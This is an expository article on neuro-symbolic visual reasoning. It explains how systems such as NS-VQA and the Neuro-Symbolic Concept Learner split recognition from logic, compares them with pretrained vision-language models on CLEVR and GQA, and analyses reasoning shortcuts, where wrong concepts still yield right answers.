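# Neuro-symbolic reasoning about visual concepts, and how it fares beside and on top of pretrained vision-language models

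## How a visual question can be split into recognition and logic

Neuro-symbolic visual reasoning systems answer questions about images by combining a neural network with explicit logic. Given the question "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?", the network, which is trained on examples, recognises what the image contains. The logic, which a person can read line by line, then derives the answer. The usual alternative is an end-to-end model, a single neural system that goes from image and question to answer with no separate logical step.

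*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes several end-to-end models of the period, most of which share a design. One network condenses the picture into a long list of numbers, a second does the same for the question, and a third uses both lists to assign a probability to every possible answer. The model gives the most probable answer. Any finding and counting of objects happens in the networks' weights, so nobody can look up which objects the model counted.

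A neuro-symbolic system starts from a list of objects. Suppose the image holds six, and the neural part describes them like this:

| Object | Shape | Colour | Left of the sphere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cube | red | yes |
| 2 | cube | red | yes |
| 3 | cube | blue | yes |
| 4 | cylinder | red | yes |
| 5 | sphere | grey | – |
| 6 | cube | red | no |

Visual concepts are properties, kinds of object or relations that can be true of something in an image, such as red, cube and left of. A concept written as a function is called a predicate. The predicate red(x) takes one object and left_of(x, y) takes two, and each returns true, false or a score. Grounding links a symbol to the image content it names. In *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) ground "orange" to the set of orange objects in a scene, and "left" to the set of pairs (A, B) in which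 A is left of B. In practice, a system can ground concepts using vectors, the lists of numbers that neural networks produce. It compares the concept's vector with each object's vector, and the score is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

Grounding also requires decisions that ordinary speech leaves open, such as whose point of view defines "left". Johnson and colleagues found that everyday spatial words depended too much on camera and context to generate clean questions, so they projected the camera's direction onto the ground and defined left, right, behind and in front relative to it.

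With the concepts settled, the question becomes a program, an explicit sequence or tree of operations:

```
count(filter_color(red, filter_shape(cube,
  relate(left, unique(filter_shape(sphere, scene()))))))
```

The program runs from the inside out. The `scene` function returns all six objects, and the inner `filter_shape` keeps the one sphere. Then `unique` takes the sphere out of its set, and raises an error if the image has two, because "the sphere" would be ambiguous. `relate` returns objects 1 to 4, the shape filter drops the cylinder, the colour filter drops the blue cube, and `count` returns 2.

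These functions belong to a domain-specific language (DSL), the small fixed set of operations from which a system builds its programs. The DSL that Johnson and colleagues define has 26 functions, each with typed inputs and outputs. For example, `relate` takes a single object and returns a set, while `count` takes a set and returns a whole number. An executor runs the program. When predicates return scores, the executor needs versions of "and", "or" and "count" that work on numbers between 0 and 1, an approach called soft logic.

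### Four jobs

Answering a visual question this way involves choosing a vocabulary of concepts, recognising those concepts in the image, supplying the rule (here, the program) and executing it. Neuro-symbolic systems differ mostly in who or what does each of these four tasks, and this is the most convenient way to compare them.

NS-VQA, which Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built for the CLEVR scenes, keeps the jobs cleanly apart. The vocabulary came with the test, whose makers had fixed three shapes, two sizes, two materials, eight colours and four spatial relations. Recognition fell to a pair of networks that Yi and colleagues trained on 4,000 synthetic images: one outlines each object and names its attributes, the other estimates its position in space. A further network supplied the rule by translating the English question into a program. The executor was ordinary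 Python code, one deterministic function for each step. (If the translation produced steps that did not fit together, the system drew an answer at random from the possible ones.)

Choosing the vocabulary, the job that looks most trivial, has caused problems before. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) traces the decline of purely symbolic AI partly to the need to define predicates and rules by hand for every task, along with its trouble with messy real-world data and its slow computation. Johnson and colleagues similarly warned that a hand-made system with CLEVR's limited set of objects and properties built in might do well on their test and still be useless in real settings. CLEVR's `filter_material` function accepts only rubber and metal, so a question about a wooden table has no program.

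A person can also write the rule. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with the task of adding two handwritten digits shown in separate images. The main rule in the logic program is that the sum of images X and Y is Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z is X2 + Y2. "Shows the digit" is a neural predicate, a network that assigns probabilities to the digits 0 to 9. A person supplies the vocabulary and the rule, and a logic engine executes the rule, so the network only has to learn recognition. The training data need not label the individual digits, because the error in the sum passes back through the logic to the network.

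Training on questions and answers is attractive because answers are cheaper to collect than labels for every object. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to teach a model to recognise colours and shapes while it learns to translate questions into programs. However, a network trained this way may learn wrong concepts that still yield right answers, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

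### Two kinds of vision-language model

The early systems trained their own recognisers, usually on images like those in the test. Pretrained vision-language models (VLMs) made this training optional. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) defines a VLM broadly as a function that takes visual and textual inputs and returns text, scores or structured predictions. Two kinds matter for reasoning with concepts, models that score how well a text fits an image and models that write text. *Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of 26,000 papers, reports that these two designs also dominate the field.

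The best-known scoring model is OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into a vector. A training batch of N pairs (N was 32,768) allows N × N combinations of an image with a text, of which only N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N real combinations and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. A user can then encode "a red cube", "a blue cube" and "a red sphere" and choose the text closest to the image, without training the model specifically on cubes. To cover a wide range of concepts, Radford and colleagues searched for pairs with 500,000 queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, whereas CLEVR has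 only fifteen attribute values.

CLIP is trained to compare the texts in a batch with one another, so its scores are good for ranking, but a predicate such as red(x) requires a judgment about one object and one word. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes SigLIP, a later model, as CLIP with a different training objective. SigLIP comes closer to a predicate because it makes a separate match-or-no-match decision for each image-text pair, but a system still has to convert its score to true or false at some threshold or use the score directly in soft logic.

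Text-generating models attach a vision encoder to a large language model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design, used in an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its vision encoder starts from the published weights of SigLIP 2, a scoring model. A small connecting network compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, the unit in which language models process text. The language model then takes in these visual tokens along with the question and writes its answer token by token. Google's Gemma also uses SigLIP 2's encoders, as *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) notes. Bordes and colleagues caution that families of VLMs overlap in how their makers train them, so it is safer to tell scoring models and text-generating models apart by what they return.

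Pretraining gives both kinds a vocabulary and a recogniser before the task begins, so any concept with a name can be tried without labelling objects for it. Whether the recognition is good enough for a given image has to be measured.

A text-generating VLM can also do more than recognition. A system's builder can ask it "Is this object red?" for each object and leave the rest to a program, which the VLM can also write. Or the builder can ask it the whole question about red cubes and take its reply as the answer, in which case it is an end-to-end model that does all four jobs. So a neuro-symbolic system that uses a text-generating VLM for recognition always has an obvious alternative, which is to have the same VLM answer directly.

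### Questions, given rules and hidden rules

The question about red cubes is a case of visual question answering. The system receives a new rule in words with each question and has to work out the steps. CLEVR is the standard synthetic benchmark, with 100,000 computer-rendered scenes of three to ten simple solids and about a million generated questions, each paired with its program. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applies the idea to 113,000 real photographs, with questions such as "What color is the apple on the white table?" Its programs draw on 2,690 classes of object, attribute and relation.

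In a deductive task the rule is fixed in advance and the system has to apply it to an image. "The image contains a red cube left of a sphere" would do as a rule. In logical notation it is

∃x ∃y: red(x) ∧ cube(x) ∧ sphere(y) ∧ left_of(x, y)

or, in words, there is an x and there is a y such that x is red, x is a cube, y is a sphere and x is left of y. The answer for each image is yes or no.

In an inductive task, the system has to infer the rule from examples. It might get six images that contain a red cube left of a sphere and six that do not, and have to find what separates them and apply it to new images. One method is program synthesis, which searches the programs of a domain-specific language (DSL) for one that fits the examples.

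Bongard problems, the classic inductive test, are a hundred puzzles by the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, each with two sets of six black-and-white drawings side by side. *Bongard-LOGO* (2020) defines a solution as a rule that every drawing in the first set obeys and every drawing in the second violates. More than one rule may qualify. Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s, show a grid of geometric designs with one piece missing and six to eight candidates to fill the gap.

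Of the two inductive tests, Bongard problems demand more recognition and Raven's matrices more logic. One Bongard problem depends on whether a shape's "neck" is horizontal or vertical, and hardly anyone would have put "neck" on a list of concepts beforehand. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) treats this need to define new visual features for each puzzle as central to Bongard problems. It describes Raven's matrices as giving up some of this perceptual richness for deeper logic.

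The same drawings can also serve a nearly deductive task. Langenfeld and colleagues run two versions. In the "verification" version, the system receives the correct rule and five pairs of example drawings, and has to sort a sixth pair. In the "solution" version, it receives all twelve drawings and has to state the rule. A system that fails at verification already has the correct rule, so its trouble is in recognising the concept or applying the rule. One that passes verification but fails the solution task probably has trouble searching for the rule.

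### What the early systems promised

The case for splitting recognition from logic rested on four promises, and each of them has a condition attached.

One reason to split recognition from logic was to reduce the training data needed. A system can learn red, blue, cube and sphere separately instead of learning "red cube" and "blue sphere" as whole descriptions, so every red object in the data helps it learn red. CLEVR's three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours allow 96 descriptions of an object, but the system has only fifteen values to learn. Fewer examples can still be expensive to label, though, and NS-VQA's recogniser needed images with every object annotated.

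By the same reasoning, a system that has learnt its concepts separately should be able to handle new combinations of them. Johnson and colleagues designed a test for this. In the training images, all cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and all cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan; in the test images, the two shapes swap colours. A difference like this between training and test data is called a distribution shift. The swap doesn't affect the program, but it may affect the network that recognises colour if every red object in its training images was round.

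Yi and colleagues also promised steps that a person can inspect. If the answer to the question about red cubes comes out as 3, a reader can check the table of objects to see whether the recogniser mistook the cylinder for a cube, and the program to see whether the question parser dropped a condition. This inspection is misleading if the entries in the table don't mean what their names suggest, for example if the column headed "red" tracks something else.

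The executor's logic is exact, so it always counts a set of two as two, however long the program is. The recogniser can make mistakes, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of judgements it makes. The table above contains seventeen judgements (six shapes, six colours and five positions relative to the sphere). If each were right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all seventeen would be right about 84 per cent of the time.

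The final answer would be right more often than that, because some errors don't change it. Calling the blue cube green has no effect, and missing object 1 while mistaking the cylinder for a cube still gives 2. Concept accuracy, the share of recognised concepts that are right, can therefore differ from task accuracy, the share of final answers that are right. In their analysis, Johnson and colleagues find such cases by removing steps from a question's program for as long as the answer stays the same. In a scene where both cubes are brown, "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" shrinks to "What color is the cube?", so a system can answer the original question correctly without finding the cylinder.

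## The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner: concepts learned from questions and answers

NS-VQA answered 99.8 per cent of CLEVR's questions correctly, against 92.6 per cent for people. To reach that accuracy, it needed annotated programs as well as its 4,000 labelled images. Yi and colleagues first trained its question parser on 270 questions paired with the correct programs, three for each of CLEVR's 90 question templates, and then tuned it on questions paired only with answers. Accuracy fell to 89.5 per cent with 180 annotated programs and to 74.4 per cent with 90.

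Such labels come automatically with rendered scenes, because the software that draws a scene starts from a list of what is in it, but photographs have no such list. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL), which Mao and colleagues presented a year after NS-VQA, is trained without object labels or programs, so it has to learn both its concepts and its parser from the answers.

### Objects and concept vectors

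Mask R-CNN, a ready-made detector, draws a box around each object. Another network turns the contents of each box into a vector and the whole image into another. NS-CL joins the two vectors because whether an object is large or on the left depends on its surroundings.

NS-VQA would now give the object its labels. NS-CL keeps the vector and passes it through a set of small networks, one per attribute, which Mao and colleagues call operators. The shape operator maps the object into a space reserved for shape, where there are also three concept vectors, for cube, sphere and cylinder. The colour operator maps the same object into a colour space with eight concept vectors. Training adjusts operators and concept vectors together, until cubes land close to the cube vector. The probability that object i is a cube is

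Pr(object i is a cube) = σ( (⟨ShapeOf(oᵢ), v_cube⟩ − γ) / τ )

Here oᵢ is the object's vector, v_cube is the concept vector and ⟨ , ⟩ is their cosine similarity. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant γ sets the similarity at which the probability is one half, and τ sets how steeply the probability rises with similarity. With illustrative values of γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.52 gives σ(3.2), or 0.96, and a similarity of 0.03 gives σ(−1.7), or 0.15.

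Each score is for one object and one word, as a predicate requires. NS-CL scores a relation such as "left" the same way, except that it joins the vectors of two objects and compares the result with the vector for "left".

### From question to program

Before a question reaches any network, hand-coded rules replace the words that name concepts with their types. "How many cubes are left of the red sphere?" becomes roughly "How many [object concept 1] are [relation 1] of the [object concept 2]?" Neighbouring descriptive words such as "red sphere" count as one concept. Because the parser works with types, it can handle a colour word that never occurred in its training questions.

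A recurrent network condenses the sentence into a vector, and from this the parser builds the program from the outside in. It chooses an operation, here `Count`. If the operation needs a concept, it picks one from those in the sentence. If the operation needs a set of objects as input, the parser calls itself to produce that input, and so on until it reaches `Scene`, which needs nothing:

```
Count(Filter(cube, Relate(left, Filter(red sphere, Scene()))))
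```

The language has thirteen such operations.

### One question through a three-object scene

In NS-VQA, each program step passes a list of objects to the next. In NS-CL, it passes a soft mask, a row of numbers giving the probability that each object in the scene belongs to the set. Suppose the scene contains, from left to right, a red cube, a blue cylinder and a red sphere. The scores below and the masks computed from them are invented.

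| Score | Object 1 (red cube) | Object 2 (blue cylinder) | Object 3 (red sphere) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| sphere | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| left of object 3 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| cube | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The program then runs as follows.

| Step | Rule | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Scene` | every object is in the set | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `Filter(red sphere)` | smallest of mask, red and sphere | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
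| pick one object | rescale so the mask sums to 1 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.992 |
| `Relate(left)` | average the "left of" scores, weighted by the mask | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| `Filter(cube)` | smaller of mask and cube | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

`Count` adds up the last row and returns 1.11, which rounds to the right answer, 1.

The filter is a soft "and", so an object's score for "red sphere" can't be higher than its score for "red". The third row is needed because `Relate` takes a single reference object. To get one, NS-CL converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and divides by the total. The odds here are 0.02, 0.05 and 9, so nearly all the weight goes to the sphere, and the `Relate` row is nearly the same as the sphere's "left of" row. The soft count can be wrong in a larger scene, where ten objects scoring 0.1 each would also add up to 1. At test time the system can avoid this by rounding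 every score to yes or no first, as NS-VQA does.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

Every step in that table is ordinary arithmetic, so training can propagate the error in the answer back through it. If the correct answer is 1, training lowers the 1.11 slightly. Part of this correction reaches the cylinder's cube score of 0.15 and rightly moves the cylinder away from the cube vector. Another part lowers object 1's entry, which was correct. Because the filter takes a minimum, that part falls entirely on the "left" score of 0.93, the smaller of the two, and leaves the cube score of 0.96 unchanged. A single question can therefore improve some scores and worsen others, and the concepts become more accurate only over many questions that pair different objects with different words. A right answer reached for the wrong reason produces hardly any correction, so the model can learn reasoning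 shortcuts.

The parser can't learn the same way, because the choice between `Count` and `Exist` is discrete and has no gradient. NS-CL instead trains it with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. The parser samples a program from its current probabilities. If the program gives the right answer, the reward is 1 and training makes that program more likely for that question; otherwise the reward is 0.

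Wrong programs can also earn the reward. If the same red object is left of both a sphere and a cube, a program that looks for something left of the cube will correctly answer a question about the sphere. Later in training, Mao and colleagues therefore enumerate all possible programs for a question, keep those that give the right answer, and weight each by the probability the parser assigns it. Wrong programs eventually fail on other scenes, and their weights shrink.

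At the start, the parser can't learn which programs are good while the concepts are random, and the concepts can't improve while the programs are nonsense. Training therefore follows a curriculum, which starts with only the simplest questions, such as the shape of the red object, about scenes with three objects. The next lesson adds short questions about relations, and the last has the full set, while the scenes grow to ten objects. Without the gradual increase in the number of objects, recognition stayed at the level of random guessing even on the simplest questions. Without the gradual increase in program length, joint training of the recogniser and parser didn't converge.

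### Results on CLEVR

Mao and colleagues trained NS-CL on 5,000 images, under a tenth of CLEVR's 70,000, with 20 questions per image. The table compares it with NS-VQA and two strong neural systems of the time, MAC and TbD. MAC shifts its attention over the image in a series of steps and learns from answers alone. TbD assembles small neural modules in the order a program specifies, and its parser learned from 700,000 annotated programs.

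| System | Annotated programs | Labels on objects | Accuracy, all training images | Accuracy, 10% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA | 270 | all attributes, 4,000 images | 99.8% | – |
| NS-CL | 0 | boxes only, 4,000 images | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC | 0 | none | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| TbD | 700,000 | none | 99.1% | 54.2% |

The systems perform about equally well when trained on all the images, but with a tenth of them the neural systems' accuracy falls sharply while NS-CL's barely changes. NS-CL's detector had already trained on 4,000 images with a box around every object, nearly as many as NS-CL's own training set, so Mao and colleagues tested whether object information explained the gap by giving it to the rival systems too. Adding object outlines raised MAC's accuracy from 67.3 to 68.4 per cent, and replacing the image with object vectors lowered it to 51.2 per cent. Mao and colleagues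 attribute the gap to NS-CL having less to learn, because filtering and counting are written into its executor, whereas MAC and TbD also have to learn how to count from examples.

The built-in executor also helps with larger scenes and longer questions than those in training. In one test the systems trained only on scenes with fewer than six objects and on short programs. On new scenes and questions of that size, NS-CL scored 98.9 per cent and TbD 98.8. On scenes of any size with programs of any length, NS-CL scored 98.8 and TbD 91.9. The test favoured the neural systems in one way, because Mao and colleagues removed questions that require counting more than six objects, which those systems couldn't handle. It was also easier because the parsers of NS-CL and TbD had trained on the full set of questions, including long ones. The result therefore shows that the executor copes with long programs,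 but leaves open whether a parser trained only on short questions could write them.

NS-VQA did less well on the test in which cubes and cylinders swap colours. Yi and colleagues found that its score fell from 99.8 to 63.9 per cent, below neural systems such as TbD, which scored 75.4, because its recogniser had learned to identify shape by colour. The fault was easy to find and fix because recognition and logic are separate. A shape recogniser that saw the images in grey brought the score back to 98.4 per cent, with no change to the parser or executor. NS-CL makes the same mistake if it learns directly from the biased images. It reached 98.9 per cent only with attribute operators that Mao and colleagues had trained beforehand and then frozen. Both fixes depended on people knowing in advance which two properties were correlated in the data.

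NS-CL's concepts can also be checked directly. It classified colour, shape, size and material correctly about 99 per cent of the time, but did less well on spatial relations, which CLEVR's questions test only indirectly. When the system fails to answer correctly, the trace often shows why. For example, when asked for the colour of a big box left of the blue metal cylinder, it stopped at the first step because it found no blue metal cylinder. It had classified the cylinder as blue, small and rubber, so the mistake was in the material.

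### What the system was given

The claim of "no annotations" needs some qualification. People drew up the thirteen operations and the list of words that name concepts, and the detector was trained on boxes. Even the curriculum depends on programs, because Mao and colleagues sorted questions into lessons by the depth of the program behind each one, which was easy because CLEVR's questions are generated from programs. They also had to add a new kind of question, such as how many objects are left of the cube, because CLEVR's own questions always follow a relation with a filter and taught the relations poorly.

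For scenes from the video game Minecraft, Mao and colleagues added two more operations by hand, one of which finds the "most" of something, such as the closest animal. NS-CL scored 93.3 per cent on these scenes, against 87.7 per cent for NS-VQA. The objects often hide one another, so the detector misplaces its boxes, and NS-VQA's recogniser learns from whichever label happens to match a misplaced box. NS-CL learns from questions and answers, which misplaced boxes don't affect.

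Wang, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Language-Mediated, Object-Centric Representation Learning*, tried to do without the detector. They joined NS-CL's executor to networks that learn to divide an image into objects by reconstructing it from a handful of separate pieces, with no boxes or outlines as training data. Training on questions also improves the division. If the system takes a coffee maker for three objects, it tends to answer questions about the scene wrongly, and learning from those errors leads it to group the pieces as one object. On images of household objects, training on questions roughly halved the share of coffee makers, blenders and toasters that the system split into several parts. The combined system answered 92.7 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 62.8 per cent when the image networks stayed fixed while the concepts were learned.

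This removed one aid but brought back another, since Wang and colleagues trained their parser on questions paired with programs. The images were also not very natural. The networks couldn't handle the small and transparent objects and busy backgrounds of the original dataset, so Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 simpler images with large objects on a clean background.

### Photographs

Mao and colleagues ran one test on real photographs, using a set of images and questions called VQS. The system had to choose among 18 candidate answers, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. NS-CL scored 44.3 per cent, MAC scored 46.2, and a plain network that rates each combination of image, question and answer, with no reasoning steps, scored 43.9. NS-CL, which was nearly perfect on CLEVR, beat the plain network by only 0.4 points, even with a detector pretrained on photographs and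 a ready-made grammatical parser in place of the one it had learned.

Nothing in those figures shows which part failed. Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, found a way to tell, using GQA's questions about photographs. They turned each question into a formula of logic and computed the probability that the formula is true, given the scores for the individual objects. "And" multiplies probabilities. "There is" takes one minus the probability that every object fails:

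Pr(there is an x such that F) = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_N)

where aᵢ is the probability that F holds for object i. Three objects at 0.5 each give 0.875, where NS-CL's rule, which takes the highest score, would give 0.5. What matters for the test is that this calculation has nothing to train. If the program is right and the answer is wrong, the fault is in the scores.

Given the correct program for each question and scores taken from human-written scene descriptions of the photographs, the logic answered 96 per cent of questions correctly. Amizadeh and colleagues checked the remaining 4 per cent by hand and found that almost all came from annotation errors. When they kept the correct programs but had a network produce the scores from the output of a standard object detector, accuracy was 51.9 per cent. The two figures come from different portions of GQA, but the 44-point gap is far too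 large for that to matter.

Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Concepts and Operations*, ran the corresponding test on NS-CL itself, after the changes needed to make it work on GQA. It scored 47.0 per cent, again with correct programs supplied. Their improved version scored 56.1 per cent, and 89.6 per cent when given human scene descriptions, close to the human score of 89.3. The recogniser had to choose among 1,313 kinds of object and 622 attributes, compared with 19 concepts in all in CLEVR, and on average it ranked the correct attribute only seventeenth. A better parser raised the share of questions translated exactly right from 85.1 to 91.2 per cent, but the share answered correctly rose only from 54.0 to 54.1.

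So on GQA the bottleneck was recognition. It is less certain how far this holds beyond GQA, because its makers generated the questions from the scene descriptions using templates. A system given the description and the program has what produced the answer, so a score close to 100 per cent is more or less guaranteed. Templates also make the language easy. On CLEVR images with questions written freely by people, Yi and colleagues report that NS-VQA reaches 67.8 per cent at best. The recogniser hardly ever goes wrong on CLEVR images, so most of the loss must come from the parser, or from questions that the fixed set of operations can't express.

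Li and colleagues also found that GQA requires rather little logical reasoning. About 59 per cent of its questions contain steps that can be removed without breaking the program, such as "little" in a question about the little boy when there is only one boy. Removing all of these steps lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Accuracy on a benchmark like this depends mostly on finding the object the noun names, so an exact executor has few chances to improve it.

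Both groups improved their systems by making the logic less strict. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a concept's vector. Li and colleagues let the length count, and training then gave frequent concepts longer vectors and so higher scores, which helps when "man" is far more common than "eraser". They also let the system weight the steps of a program. In their example, the system was asked whether there was a bag that was not black. The only bag was black, but the system answered yes because the strong score for "bag" outweighed the weak one for "not black". Doubling the score for "not black" corrected the answer. Amizadeh and colleagues added a small network that adjusts the probabilities according to the words of the question, and accuracy rose from 51.5 to 54.8 per cent. However, on the questions that plain logic could already answer, the error rate rose from 2.4 to 6.3 per cent.

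### Where pretraining already had the advantage

The same experiment gave an early view of how a pretrained model gets around poor recognition. Amizadeh and colleagues divided GQA's questions by whether their plain logic answered them correctly from the detector's output, then tested MAC and LXMERT on each group. LXMERT, a neural model pretrained on large amounts of paired images and text, received the same detector output as the others. On the questions the logic got wrong, MAC was right 30.5 per cent of the time and LXMERT 38.4 per cent. Over all the questions, MAC scored 55.4 per cent and LXMERT 61.1 per cent.

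Amizadeh and colleagues read this as better reasoning under uncertainty, helped by what LXMERT had learned in pretraining. They are surely right in part, since a model asked about a broken wooden chair can ignore an uncertain detection of "broken" if there is only one chair in the room. But their measure scores a model just as highly if it answers "wood" because most tables are wooden. LXMERT also missed 17.9 per cent of the questions that plain logic had answered correctly from the same detector output, so it compensated for poor recognition but also made mistakes where recognition was good enough. On GQA the first effect was larger. In Li and colleagues' comparison on the official test questions, their symbolic system reached 56.4 per cent, LXMERT 60.3 and the best neural system 63.2.

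### The case for concepts in 2025

In their 2025 overview, Mao and colleagues claim four advantages for systems built from separately learned concepts: they need less data, handle new combinations, can add concepts over time and can carry concepts over to new tasks. The first two rest on the CLEVR results above. (The overview puts NS-CL's lead with a tenth of the data at 14 per cent, but the 2019 figures give about 30 points over the closest rival.)

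In a 2019 test of adding concepts, the systems trained on scenes without purple objects and then received 100 images that contained some. NS-CL scored 93.9 per cent on questions about scenes with purple objects, 6.1 points more than TbD. In a test of carrying concepts over to another task, NS-CL used its CLEVR concepts, with no further training of the recogniser, to match images with captions such as "There is a box right of a cylinder". It scored 97.0 per cent, against 68.9 for an ordinary neural network trained on the task. TbD did just as well as NS-CL on captions that can also be phrased as CLEVR questions, so NS-CL's advantage over TbD was that it could express the other captions.

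*Super-CLEVR* (2022) gives some independent support for the claim about new combinations. It compared four existing systems on a synthetic benchmark that changes one factor at a time between training and test. All four struggled with the changes, but NS-VQA held up better than the others when the mix of objects or their combinations shifted. A version of NS-VQA that kept the recogniser's uncertainty in the reasoning steps, as NS-CL's soft mask does, beat all four on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

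These are all rendered scenes, and recognition is close to perfect in most of them. The advantages there are real but depend on that recognition. Learning "red" once and reusing it reduces the data needed for combinations, but not the data needed to learn a rare word, and most of the thousands of words in the vocabulary needed for photographs are rare. Li and colleagues saw signs of this in the concept vectors, whose learned lengths varied erratically for rare concepts, probably for lack of examples.

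Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the predefined operations are a drawback of the approach and that a predefined set of concepts is too restrictive for many real uses. Nobody has yet found a way for a system to design its own curriculum. Replacing the small language with a general one such as Python would allow loops and recursion, but learning concepts through a program's steps is much harder when the program can branch and repeat.

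One remedy they describe for the closed vocabulary is to have a large language model translate the question and invent concept names as needed. The system must still learn a vector for each new name from examples. A robotics system they cite avoids this step by using a large pretrained vision-language model to recognize object properties. They report that it needed less data than fine-tuning a pretrained model, the usual practice, and coped better with objects and tasks it had not encountered before.

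## Right answers from wrong concepts: reasoning shortcuts

NS-CL learned its concepts from answers alone and got nearly all of them right on CLEVR, probably in large part because many of the questions ask for an attribute outright, such as the colour of the cube. The answer to such a question is almost a label for the concept. When answers reveal less about the individual concepts, a system can answer every question correctly even though its concepts don't mean what their names say.

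Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), explain reasoning shortcuts with a self-driving car. A network predicts whether a dashcam image contains a red light and whether it contains a pedestrian. The rule is that the car must stop if either is present and may go otherwise. The training data pair each image with the correct action but don't label the lights or the pedestrians.

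### From concepts to a label

Many neuro-symbolic systems turn the network's judgements into a label with the same formula:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · 1[the rule gives label y for c]

Here x is the image, y is a label such as "stop", and c is one complete assignment of values to the concepts, such as "red light yes, pedestrian no". The bracket equals 1 if the rule maps c to y and 0 otherwise. The probability of a label is therefore the total probability of all the assignments that lead to it. If the rule forbids some assignments, the sum also needs rescaling so that the labels' probabilities add up to 1. The program in the first section that adds handwritten digits works this way.

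Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and the system treats the two judgements as independent.

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.08 | go |

The first three rows add up to 0.92, the probability of "stop". If the correct action is to stop, training adjusts the network to push that number towards 1. Swapping the network's two outputs, so that "red light" gets 0.2 and "pedestrian" 0.9, also swaps the probabilities in the second and third rows, but the total is still 0.92. The two networks give different probabilities for what is in the road, but they have the same training error and receive an equally strong correction.

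### Counting the shortcuts

There are four true situations: a red light only, a pedestrian only, both, or neither. If all four occur in the training data and the network is always certain, it learns one of 4⁴ = 256 possible maps from true situations to reported ones.

Most of them give wrong actions somewhere. "Neither" is the only situation in which the car may go, so the network has to report it as "neither". The other three all mean stop, so the network can report each of them as any of the three. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps with perfect labels, and only one of them is the intended map. Here it is beside three of the 26 shortcuts:

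| True situation | Intended | Names swapped | All red lights | Always both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | both |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | both |
| both | both | both | red light | both |

Marconato and colleagues' general count follows the same reasoning. If M assignments share a label, they contribute a factor of M^M. The number of shortcuts is the product of these factors over all labels, minus 1 for the intended map, which here gives 1¹ × 3³ − 1 = 26. The number grows very fast as concepts are added. If the car also has to recognise green lights, and only one of the eight assignments means "go", the factor for "stop" is 7⁷, or 823,543.

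More images of the same four situations don't help, because all 27 maps already label them correctly. The network can also take a shortcut without being certain of the concepts. If it splits its probability between "red light only" and "pedestrian only", all of that probability still counts towards "stop". For systems that use the formula above, though, these mixed shortcuts are all blends of the ones in the count, so a task with a count of zero has no shortcuts.

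### When the rule changes

Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut does no harm if the only aim is accurate actions under the original rule. It becomes a problem when somebody reuses the concepts. In their example, the car becomes an ambulance, and a new exception to the rule lets it drive on in an emergency unless there is a pedestrian.

An ambulance could use the network that reports every pedestrian as a red light, with a switch for the crew to signal an emergency. If a person steps into the road during an emergency, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian. The executor then follows the new rule exactly by applying the exception, and the ambulance drives on.

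Of the 27 maps, 15 send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another eight keep pedestrians safe but stop the ambulance at red lights it should pass, and the remaining four give the right action in every situation.

The same error undermines the promise that a person can check the system's reasoning by inspecting its steps. When the original car stops for a pedestrian, its trace gives a red light as the reason. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would have the same flaw, because it would cover whatever the network reports as a pedestrian rather than actual pedestrians.

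### What governs the count, and what the remedies cost

The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the coverage of the training data, the maps the network can learn, and the loss (the quantity that training minimises). Each can be changed, but doing so has drawbacks.

A rule allows shortcuts when several assignments share a label. If the car had to output 2 × (red light) + (pedestrian), each situation would have its own number from 0 to 3 and there would be no shortcuts. Few real tasks have such a rule, but an expert can sometimes add a constraint. If red and green lights exclude each other, a network can't report a pedestrian in front of a green light as a red light. This requires expertise, and it is impossible for some tasks. Changing the rule of addition, for example, would change what addition means.

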